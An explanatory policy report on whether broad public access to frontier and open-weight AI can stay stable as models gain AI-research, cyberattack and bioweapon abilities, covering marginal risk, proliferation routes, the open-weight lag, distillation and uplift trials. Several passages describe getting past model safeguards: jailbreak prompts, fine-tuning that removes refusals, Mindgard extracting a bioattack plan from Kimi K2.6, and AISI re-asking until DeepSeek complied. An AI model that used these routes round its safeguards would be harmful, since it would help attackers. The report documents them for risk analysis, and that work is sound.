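# Can the Public Keep Broad Access to AI That Can Build Better AI and New Weapons?

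## What broad access means and what would make it stable

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. The company that trains it decides who may use it: its own staff, a few chosen partners, anyone with an account, or anyone with enough hardware to run a downloaded copy. Broad access means the general public can use the model at ordinary prices, either through an account or by running a downloaded copy. The choice of who gets access used to be mostly commercial, but it became a security matter as models got better at finding flaws in software and answering expert questions in biology, and developers began to plan for models that do AI research themselves. The dispute is over whether the public can keep its access as these abilities grow.

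### From staff-only use to open weights

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine its output for a given input. Training may cost a developer a great deal of money, but the weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can copy it and run the model on their own or rented machines. They can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further on new data) for far less than the original training cost.

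*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes access as a spectrum that runs from internal use to the unrestricted release of weights, data and code. As access widens, the provider gives up its controls a few at a time.

| Form of access | Who can use the model | What the provider keeps | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff only | The developer's employees | Every control | Outside users and outside scrutiny |
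| Hosted, selected partners | Vetted organisations | Choice of each user, monitoring, filters, the off switch | Direct authority over the people using the model |
| Hosted, general public | Anyone with an account | Monitoring, filters, updates, suspension of accounts, the off switch | Individual vetting of users, unless it adds checks |
| Download for approved users | Holders of a copy | Choice of recipients, contracts with them | Sight of what they do, forced updates, recall |
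| Open weights | Anyone with the hardware | Safeguards trained into the model, licence terms | Choice of recipients, and any means of stopping them from removing the safeguards |

A major difference between forms of access is whether a copy of the model leaves the provider's servers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, points out that identity checks, filters on requests and answers, and oversight of deployment all require the developer to control the interface between user and model. Publishing the model removes that interface. The US government report *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (NTIA, 2024) gives the example of Mixtral 8x7b, which the French company Mistral AI released over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed so that no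 single party can control distribution.

Safeguards on hosted models also fail. Users get round filters with specially written prompts ("jailbreaks"), and some providers offer fine-tuning, which can override a model's refusals. But a provider who notices can still intervene.

People cannot always use a model that they can obtain. Solaiman (2025), in *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, separates availability from accessibility, which depends on cost, ease of use and how well the model does what the user needs, such as working in a less common language. Llama 3 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, was too expensive for many people to run. ChatGPT users only have to type into a text box, and the man who blew up a Cybertruck outside a Trump building on New Year's Day 2025 had used it to work on his plan. An easy hosted service may therefore reach more amateurs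 who want to do harm than a huge open-weight model does. But amateurs do not have to remove an open-weight model's safeguards themselves, since Tse and colleagues note that a professional team can strip them once and republish the result for everybody else.

In 2026 companies were using most of these forms at once. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release because of its cyberattack abilities and offered it through a restricted programme, Project Glasswing. The public could use hosted models through accounts. In a staged release, Z.AI gave GLM-5.3 first to vetted security partners, then opened hosted access more widely, and finally published the weights. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, Semafor reported in August 2026.

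### Two capabilities and three tests

One of the two capabilities is doing a substantial part of AI research: proposing experiments, writing training code, running tests and using the results to make a stronger model. A group's progress then depends less on how many researchers it employs. Zhang finds that major developers commonly plan for automated AI research as a threat, alongside biological weapons and cyberattacks. Automated research harms nobody by itself, but it could let someone with a fairly safe model build an unsafe one.

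The other capability is helping people to design or make weapons. The definition in NTIA's report covers models that substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or that enable powerful cyber operations by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards against such use. For a known weapon, the model supplies expertise that the user lacks. Governments have had time to prepare detection, treatments and controls on materials for known weapons, but they may have no such preparations for a new one.

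Access can be broad for some years without being stable. It deserves the word if it passes three tests.

For broad access to be stable, society doesn't have to prevent all misuse, but it must be able to survive it as AI becomes more capable. Whether it can depends on the society as much as on the model. Tse and colleagues weigh three sources of exposure (where people deploy the model, who might abuse it, and what it can do) against societal resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm. The same model can therefore be tolerable in a country with good disease surveillance and hospitals that keep their software patched, but intolerable in a country without them.

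Broad access also must not push rival companies to cut back on safety. If a company cuts its testing short because a competitor has just published a comparable model, broad access has raised the danger even if no member of the public misuses either model.

Governments must also not end access abruptly. A policy of allowing everything until the first mass-casualty attack and almost nothing afterwards would not meet this condition, however generous it looked beforehand. Such a ban would also work badly, because it could stop hosted services and future releases but would not remove the weights already in circulation, and law-abiding users would be the first to stop using them.

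Passing these tests matters because broad access has real benefits. NTIA argues that open weights spread control of the market beyond a few developers and let hospitals or banks use a model without sending their data to anyone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that open weights make safety research possible outside the companies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observed that people who care most about safety can end up on either side, because openness lets more people repair a model's flaws but also lets more people exploit them. Malo Bourgon, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warned a Canadian parliamentary committee that open proliferation "in perpetuity" could produce an unstable and uncontrollable world, but in the same testimony, on openparliament.ca, he favoured open release of every model that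 does not carry such risks. The disagreement, at least with critics like him, is about which models are too dangerous to release openly.

### Marginal risk

Most attempts to draw the line use marginal risk, which is the harm that a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already allow. If a chatbot repeats what a search engine would have found, its marginal risk is close to zero, even if the text is alarming. Under NTIA's three conditions, the risk must be greater with published weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from ordinary technology or less capable AI, and greater than the risk from weights that are already public. In practice the baseline is often other models. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compared the company's planned open-weight release with closed models and three open ones that anyone could already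 download: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

This is a sensible way to avoid banning things that make no difference, but the baseline moves, because each release becomes part of the existing tools against which developers judge the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases can add up to a substantial one. In a hypothetical case where each of twelve releases raised the yearly count of successful attacks by 5 per cent over the previous level, no single increase would look alarming, but together they would raise the count by about 80 per cent. NTIA also cautions that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to distribute another. It concedes that researchers mostly study models that are already out, so the evidence that would justify holding a model back may arrive only after its release. In 2024 the agency concluded that the evidence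 could not settle whether restrictions were warranted, and it recommended monitoring.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Marginal risk compares one release with the last, so it does not show whether a long series of releases is survivable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom addresses that larger question in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

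Bostrom's main example is a world in which a nuclear bomb needs only glass, metal and a battery, instead of kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Secrecy would fail because other physicists would discover the same method, and confiscation would fail because glass is everywhere. Punishment would deter most people, but Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would be beyond deterrence. He calls these people the "apocalyptic residual".

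Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals before they act, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. Devastation here means at least 15 per cent of the world's population dying, or global output falling by more than half for over a decade.

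The easier a weapon is to make, the less destructive it has to be to threaten civilisation. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, Bostrom thinks most cities might well escape. If the same effort produced a pathogen that could kill billions from a single release, he would expect civilisation to fall within a few years. He sees limited promise in giving up technology or changing people's motives, which leaves far more effective preventive policing and global governance. The policing could go as far as having everyone wear a camera and microphone around their neck. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks because he considers them well known.

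Bostrom claims only that nobody should be confident that the hypothesis is false. Michael Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) calls the rough opposite the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that ruinous capabilities of this kind are extremely unlikely to appear even under present institutions. Nielsen thinks that many people's views of AI risk tacitly depend on which of the two they accept. The economist Robin Hanson replied to Bostrom in a 2018 blog post, also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, that he had yet to see data showing small groups growing more destructive over time. He also worried that extreme, improbable scenarios make for bad policy. The missing trend is a good objection to the claim that the world has already become more fragile, but it is weaker evidence about the future. Hanson quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who also found no strong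 trend and remarked that the heavier weapons need big support teams. An AI model that could replace much of a team's expertise would remove part of that obstacle, though not the need for materials and equipment.

### Attempts times success

A small sum shows why access and capability have to be considered together. All its numbers are invented.

Successful attacks per year = people with access × share who attempt an attack × share of attempts that succeed

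Suppose a billion people have access and one in 50 million of them attempts an attack each year, which makes 20 attempts a year. If 1 per cent succeed, the average is 0.2 successes a year, or one every five years. If a more capable model raises the success rate to 5 per cent, the average rises to one a year, even though the number of users and the share who attempt attacks haven't changed. The marginal risk is smaller than the total, because some attempts might have succeeded with older tools. If 0.2 per cent of the same attempts would have succeeded that way, the less capable model adds 0.16 successes a year.

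*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) uses the same multiplication to model how long a civilisation survives. It assumes that *E* actors each hold the means to end civilisation and that each has a probability *P* of using it in any given year. The chance of surviving *y* years is then (1 − *P*) raised to the power *E* × *y*, and the median survival time is roughly 0.7 / (*E* × *P*) years. The same formula can estimate the wait for a first successful attack. With the invented numbers, the median wait is three and a half years at a 1 per cent success rate and about eight months at 5 per cent.

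To estimate *E*, Sotos counted about 180,000 people with five or more papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) uses his formula to calculate that if each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating a civilisation-ending plague, the median time until such a plague would be 3.8 years. That figure deserves little weight as a prediction. Nobody has measured that probability, and five papers do not show that someone can make and deliver the weapon, as Sotos's definition of *E* requires.

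The calculation leaves out defence and deterrence. Vaccines, patches and screening of DNA orders lower the success rate or the damage per success, and defenders are among the billion users. Deterrence lowers the number of attempts, though not among people who accept their own destruction. If one person in a million would accept that, there are 1,000 such people among a billion users, so an estimate of 20 attempts a year already assumes that nearly all of them do nothing in a given year.

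Restricting access sometimes helps less than the multiplication implies. Halving the number of users halves the expected number of attacks. But Bostrom reckons that halving the apocalyptic residual, the people willing to cause mass destruction, might cut the risk of devastation by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows within several orders of magnitude how many such people it would take. By the same reasoning, halving the number of people with access would cut that risk by about as little, and a restriction would have to shrink the number many times over to reduce the risk substantially.

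The sum also treats attempts as independent when they are not. A first success attracts imitators, and a method that works once may work everywhere until someone fixes the weakness. One good patch can also defeat a hundred attempts. An average of one success in five years could therefore mean twenty years with no successful attacks, then four in a month. Hospitals and emergency services would find that much harder to survive than four attacks spread evenly.

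## How a frontier capability reaches everyone

A company that keeps its best model on its own servers controls who uses that model, but others can still get the capability. They can steal the weights or buy access from an account holder. Competitors can work out the same techniques or train on the model's answers, and may then publish what they have built. Meanwhile, the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability keeps falling. These routes differ in speed and in who gets the capability, since a thief may keep a stolen model private, while anyone can download published weights.

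### Theft and resold accounts

Theft is potentially the fastest route, because someone who steals a model's weights gets its full capability without training anything. It takes a break-in or a disloyal insider, and then computers powerful enough to run the model. Leaks by authorised holders have the same effect. In 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and somebody put them online about a week later.

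The main obstacle to stealing a frontier model is the developer's security. The size of the file helps a little, since terabytes leaving a network are easier to notice than a document. A government that stole a model for its own advantage would have good reason not to publish it, so theft may add only one dangerous user rather than millions. Measurements of the frontier lag don't account for theft, although a single stolen model posted online could eliminate the lag overnight.

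To sell access to a model, resellers only need accounts that the provider hasn't caught yet. VPN Central's *Anthropic Exposes Chinese AI Labs' Claude Distillation Attacks with 16M+ Exchanges* describes proxy services that resold access to Anthropic's Claude models despite the company's restrictions on China. The buyer gets the current model immediately, but with its filters, and loses access when the provider closes the account.

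### Catching up independently

A rival that wants to build its own equivalent needs researchers, data and a great deal of computing power, or compute. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, examines how far a poorer developer can get without that much compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined.

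The rival doesn't have to reinvent everything, though. Researchers talk and change jobs, and once one company has shown that something is possible, others have a reason to assign people to it. Within seven months after Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the structure of proteins, a small academic team that knew only the outlines of its design had built a similar system, RoseTTAFold. It scored about 80 per cent on a standard accuracy measure, compared with 90 for AlphaFold 2. After OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning model" (one trained to work through a problem at length before answering), several companies built their own within months, some using several times less training compute.

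Ideas spread faster than labs can train models that use them. Epoch AI allows about three months for a new training run, and the leading lab keeps improving its models during that time. MiniMax and Zhipu still use more compute for experiments than for final training, which suggests that copying has not removed the need to experiment.

Improving an existing model can be much quicker. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the two models share a base model and that all of GLM-5.3's gains came from post-training, the training that follows a model's basic training on text.

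The public gets the result only if the rival publishes it. Since 2025 the strongest open-weight models have come from Chinese companies, according to the Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese*, but companies change their minds about openness. Alibaba kept its flagship models closed from late 2025, then in July 2026 promised open weights for its new one, days after President Xi Jinping praised open-source AI in a speech. According to Epoch AI, Baidu abandoned its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek published R1, while Meta edged away from openness even though Mark Zuckerberg had written an essay in favour of it. If two or three companies closed their flagships, the frontier lag would grow even if no developer had lost any technical ability.

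### Falling cost

Even if nobody published, more and more developers could afford to train a model of a given ability. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites an estimate that the efficiency of language models doubles every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 13 months. Over five years, that interval implies a reduction in compute of between 25-fold and about 2,500-fold, which supports a large fall in cost but is too wide to predict a particular price. The paper also cites a projection from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that the cost of training to a given level falls about a thousandfold in five years. At that rate, training a model in 2029 to match the best of 2024 would cost about as much as a family car.

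*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* disputes such claims of exponential progress. It argues that many of the gains are optimisations for a particular set-up and eventually reach a limit, while others, such as training from human feedback, matter but can't be measured as efficiency gains. If that is right, extrapolating from a few good years will underestimate the cost of future training.

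The evidence on the cost of using a model is more direct. According to a summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* from August 2025, models that fit on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026, compares running costs. A long simulated cyberattack, in which the model processed 100 million tokens (fragments of text), cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. The cheaper runs also achieved less, but on tasks that both Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro solved every time, Opus cost $12.50 a task and V4-Pro cost 28 cents.

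### How long is the lag?

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged the best models overall by an average of four months since January. It compared them using its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the most recent date on which the best model overall was not significantly better. To allow for noise, it recalculated the scores on many random resamples of the benchmark results and counted an open-weight model as level with an older leader if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of them.

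This test is lenient because two models can count as equal if their uncertainty ranges overlap enough. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model of April 2026, scored 151.6, so it could count as equal to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had scored 153.5 five months earlier. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to score higher, the average lag rose to six months. The average difference in score was 8 points, about as large as the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch study found an average lag of three months for the period from January 2023 to October 2025.

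Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more for public ones. Closed companies also sometimes hold back their best models, which then have too few public results to be scored.

AISI's estimate of four to seven months covers only computer security and comes from tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The institute gave models 70 short tasks, the easiest meant for technical people without security training and the hardest for experts. It also tested them in "cyber ranges", simulated networks where a model must link many steps into one attack. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

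V4-Pro did about as well on the short tasks as Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier, but it did worse than the weaker Sonnet 4.5 on the range called The Last Ones. In earlier internal tests of models released between January and September 2025, AISI had found that open-weight models lagged by six to ten months. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because there are few of them and they have no active defenders. It also didn't try especially hard to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

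Several groups tested GLM-5.2, and the results depended heavily on the measure. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared it with closed models on overall ability and, separately, on cyber skills. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Intelligence Index from the company Artificial Analysis, another composite of benchmarks.

| Measure | Closed model that GLM-5.2 roughly matched | Lag |
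|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Cyber skills (CAISI) | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | About 4 months |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | About 4 months |
| Overall ability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | About 6 months |
| Cyber ranges (AISI) | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |

In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3, by then the best open-weight model on its cyber index, was six to seven months behind the frontier. Both the model and the index differed from those in AISI's tests, so this doesn't show that the lag had grown since then. For general ability, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites outside data that put the lag at four to eight months. The published figures don't support an estimate much more precise than roughly four to eight months.

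### Why an average misleads about a dangerous skill

A composite score averages over mathematics, coding, general knowledge and other subjects, but misuse may depend on one skill that improves suddenly. Epoch AI concluded from about fifteen cyber benchmarks that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release, was a major advance in exploit development, the work of turning a software flaw into a usable attack. AISI saw some of its largest jumps so far in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, and warned that its lag figure doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat them. The figure is the age of the closed models that open-weight models have already matched, so it can't show how long they will take to match Mythos Preview.

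The overall lag can also overstate how much time defenders have. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 is closer to the frontier in cyber skills than in overall ability, so anyone who planned defences around the overall lag would have had two months less than expected.

Evaluators usually test what a closed model can do, but the public gets a version with filters. An attacker whom the filters stop may therefore first get useful help from an open-weight model, even one that tests as months behind. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused AISI's requests only occasionally, and AISI got past those refusals by asking again a few times. These figures are of little use for biology, and AISI itself warns against inferring anything about other capabilities from its cyber results.

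### Kimi K3

The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026) reports that it published them on 27 July. In the eleven days between, people could use K3, but Moonshot could still have withdrawn it.

On general benchmarks, the lag had almost gone. In mid-July, K3 ranked fourth in the world on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and two configurations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to the Atlantic Council. K3 was much further from the frontier in cyber skills, which the British and American institutes tested before the weights came out. They published the results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

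One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 real vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The Decoder reported that K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24, while the leading American models averaged about 76. The worst outcome for a victim is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target machine. K3 achieved this on none of the 41 vulnerabilities, while the strongest models achieved it on an average of 20.

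On The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest models did so in six or seven. Its first success came not long after theirs, but it was far less reliable. A criminal who can try ten badly defended companies may care less about reliability than about whether the model can succeed at all.

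UK AISI and CAISI call these results preliminary because they could run only some of their tests under K3's hosting arrangements, and K3's overall cyber score is based on ExploitBench alone. They also ran the American models with safeguards switched off, to see the most each could do. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks.

Downloading K3 is much easier than running it. Compressed to 4 bits per parameter, its weights take up 1.4 terabytes, and a computer needs further memory to run the model. The Atlantic Council describes a new class of laptops with up to 128 gigabytes of memory, which can run models of around 120 billion parameters. Eleven of them would be just enough to hold K3's weights. Most people who want to use K3 will have to rent a server or pay a company that hosts it. A host can monitor users and turn them away, but they can go to another host, and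 an organisation that runs K3 on its own servers has no host to monitor or refuse it.

Using the model well takes more than hardware. An attacker has to write software that lets the model use tools and recover from mistakes over a long task, and has to know enough to notice when the model has gone wrong. AISI couldn't tell whether models stalled on its ranges because they lacked security knowledge or because they couldn't sustain a long plan. Better software might help with the second problem after the weights are released, without new training. The abilities measured in the week of release are therefore a minimum for what people will eventually get from the same weights. Smaller models trained on K3's answers will probably run on ordinary machines later, with some loss of ability.

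### Distillation

Distillation is one explanation for how Chinese developers are only months behind the American leaders despite having far less compute. It means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). In the original technique, the student learns from all the probabilities that the teacher assigns to possible next words. Outsiders normally see only the text that a hosted model produces, so they send it a great many questions and train the student on the answers.

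Distillation doesn't take an enormous amount of text. DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller ones with about 800,000 examples, which Epoch AI estimates at some 4 billion tokens. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9 per cent, so small models lose much of R1's ability.

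Epoch AI tentatively guesses, from this and other patchy evidence, that distillation reduces the compute needed for a broad range of skills several-fold, but by less than tenfold. The savings on a single narrow skill can be much larger. Distillation doesn't replace reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. A developer that wants a strong reasoning model will probably still have to build practice environments and do that training itself.

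The dispute over distillation became public in February 2026 with Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The company alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of fewer than 700 per account. It attributed about 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. According to VPN Central, the accounts mixed these requests with legitimate ones. Anthropic traced the traffic through network addresses, payment patterns and data about individual researchers. Outsiders can't easily check the attribution, because the evidence is mostly in Anthropic's own records.

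Anthropic accuses the three companies of using false accounts and breaking its terms and regional restrictions. It calls the method itself legitimate, and frontier companies use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. Fortune (2026) treated the line between such campaigns and standard industry practice as an open question.

In July, after Moonshot announced K3 but before it published the weights, the Trump administration accused the company of distilling American models. According to GZERO Media, Moonshot denied the accusation, and several AI researchers doubted that it was technically plausible. The February figures aren't enough to decide whether it is true, since they cover earlier traffic to one provider and come from a competitor of Moonshot. If Epoch is right about the limits of distillation, distillation alone is unlikely to have produced K3, but it could well have made K3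 cheaper to build.

The Decoder suggested that distillation may explain K3's weakness at exploits. This makes some sense, because a distilled model can only learn from the answers the original model gives, and public versions of American models have safeguards against requests for exploits. But the explanation doesn't fit GLM-5.2, which was closer to the frontier in cyber skills than overall. Moonshot may instead have put less training into security.

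### Does non-proliferation buy only a few months?

The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor argues that there is no secret ingredient to protect, because the main training techniques are well known and rivals quickly reproduce whatever a leader has shown to be possible. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) made a similar argument about cyber capabilities in June, but the K3 tests a month later suggest that it was premature for the hardest exploits. Even so, people who disagree about policy give similar figures for how far rivals lag behind the leader. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wants a ban on industrial-scale distillation, says that distillation can bring Chinese models within a few months of American ones, the Hindustan Times reports.

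"A few months" is a fair description of the lag in 2026. It is weaker as a limit on what non-proliferation could achieve, because every measurement comes from a period when distillation and the other routes were at least partly open. Kapoor replies that the gap hasn't grown even though companies already hide their models' reasoning from users and Anthropic already bars Chinese customers. But if Anthropic's allegation is even roughly true, those barriers worked poorly. Their failure would show that distillation is hard to stop, but it would be little evidence of how long the lag would be if someone did stop it.

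By a rough calculation, losing distillation could lengthen a Chinese developer's lag from today's four months to between eight and twelve. Suppose that training efficiency doubles every 8.4 months, the estimate Kembery cites, and that the developer's compute doubles every eight months, which is an invented figure. Its effective compute then doubles about every four months. Suppose also that distillation cuts the compute it needs by a factor of two to four, a cautious reading of Epoch's "several-fold". Losing distillation would then set it back one or two doublings, or four to eight months. If chip controls also kept its compute flat, only efficiency would improve, and the lag would be more like twelve to twenty-one months.

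The true effect could be smaller, because developers would still have the answers they have already collected, and the pressure might push them towards better methods of their own. The 150,000 DeepSeek exchanges that Anthropic detected are also few compared with the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to distil R1, so they probably don't explain much of DeepSeek's position. According to the Hindustan Times, Zhipu says it trained GLM-5.2 entirely on Huawei chips, which suggests that American hardware isn't indispensable either.

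However, the compute gap may widen on its own as American companies finish their new data centres. Epoch AI quotes Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, as saying that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be growing. Overall, a lag of around a year is plausible if distillation stopped, but a lag of several years is hard to defend on present evidence.

Stopping distillation completely is no longer possible, because developers can also distill from published models. The Atlantic Council notes that the American company Thinking Machines Lab has disclosed using Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in some of the training of its open-weight model, Inkling. Anyone with enough hardware can now do the same with K3, and Moonshot has no account to suspend. Distilling from K3 won't take a developer far beyond K3's level, so closed companies can still protect whatever they build next until others catch up by the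 other routes.

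## What AI adds to attack and defence in biology and computer security

How much a dangerous capability helps an attacker depends on what the attacker lacks. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, compares each attacker's position to a ladder with some rungs already in place. A state laboratory has staff, equipment and materials, and may lack only a rare kind of specialist. A trained biologist working alone has the knowledge but fewer of the materials. A novice has almost nothing. A model useless to one may be very useful to another, so no single figure for uplift can cover all three.

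Biology and computer security also differ in how much of an attack happens on a computer. With suitable software tools, a model can itself break into a network. A biological attack still needs someone to physically make, test and release a weapon, and a chatbot can only advise them.

### Novices in a laboratory

It is easy to get alarming text out of a model, but researchers need a control group to find out whether that text would help an attacker. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how the security company Mindgard bypassed the safeguards of the open-weight model Kimi K2.6, which then offered a plan for a biological attack. This doesn't show whether the plan would work, or whether someone with a search engine would have got just as far.

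*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. For eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked on their own in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, had the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet.

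The tasks modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy. Participants knew the goals but got no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The main outcome was success in all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

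| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Growing cells, those who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The group without AI did slightly better on the main outcome, by one person. But AI did seem to speed people up. Those who had it succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and for 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. Of these three differences, only the last was statistically significant.

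They were also more likely to start a task. Some people who want to do harm presumably give up before their first attempt. A model that got them to try would increase the number of attempts, even if it didn't raise the success rate.

After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI may have slightly reduced novices' chances or more than doubled them, but a fivefold or greater increase is very unlikely.

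The models' worst failures were in the DNA task, where they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants in both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching. Participants who used the models more were no better at growing cells.

### Why the trial can't settle the question for newer models

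The trial was too small because the tasks turned out to be harder than the researchers expected. They had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few participants finished that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. Its finding of "no significant difference" is therefore weak evidence against a moderate effect.

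The study also used models from mid-2025, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. Newer models may have fixed some of the problems but not others. Wrong DNA sequences are a software problem, and Hong and colleagues mention later biology tools that make significantly fewer such errors. Sterile technique is harder to learn from text, although novices in both groups were better at growing cells than the researchers had expected. Users will probably get better at asking for help.

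On the other hand, the trial made some things easier than they would be for an attacker. Participants had an equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or combine the separate tasks into one project. The paper says that the result isn't a worst-case estimate. OpenAI sought such an estimate when it deliberately trained its open-weight model gpt-oss for misuse.

Results from written tests are more worrying. In one study that CSIS cites, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. The trial detected no effect in the laboratory, which is a good reason to distrust written tests of novices. But the gap between written and laboratory results may not last, and the public laboratory evidence on novices still stops at mid-2025.

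### Two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons

Companies release models much faster than anyone can run laboratory trials, so they decide on safeguards by using quicker tests and stated thresholds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, uses two.

The CB-1 threshold covers known chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. CB-2 covers new weapons. A model crosses it if it can "functionally substitute" for the world-leading experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing one. A well-resourced team could then go from design to deployment without recruiting such an expert.

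In 2026 Anthropic treated its strongest models as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. In June, it called the CB-2 judgement on Mythos 5 "much less clear" than for earlier models, and said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced threat actors. It reached the same two conclusions about Claude Opus 5, and again about Mythos 5.1 in September. It also treats Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities.

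The CB-1 judgement is partly a precaution. The summary of the September document says without qualification that Mythos 5.1 has the capability, but the detailed section says this is hard to state with full confidence. Much of the evidence comes from written tests. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on virology questions with images, while experts averaged 0.22. Hong and colleagues chose their models partly for high scores on the same kind of test, but those models gave novices little help.

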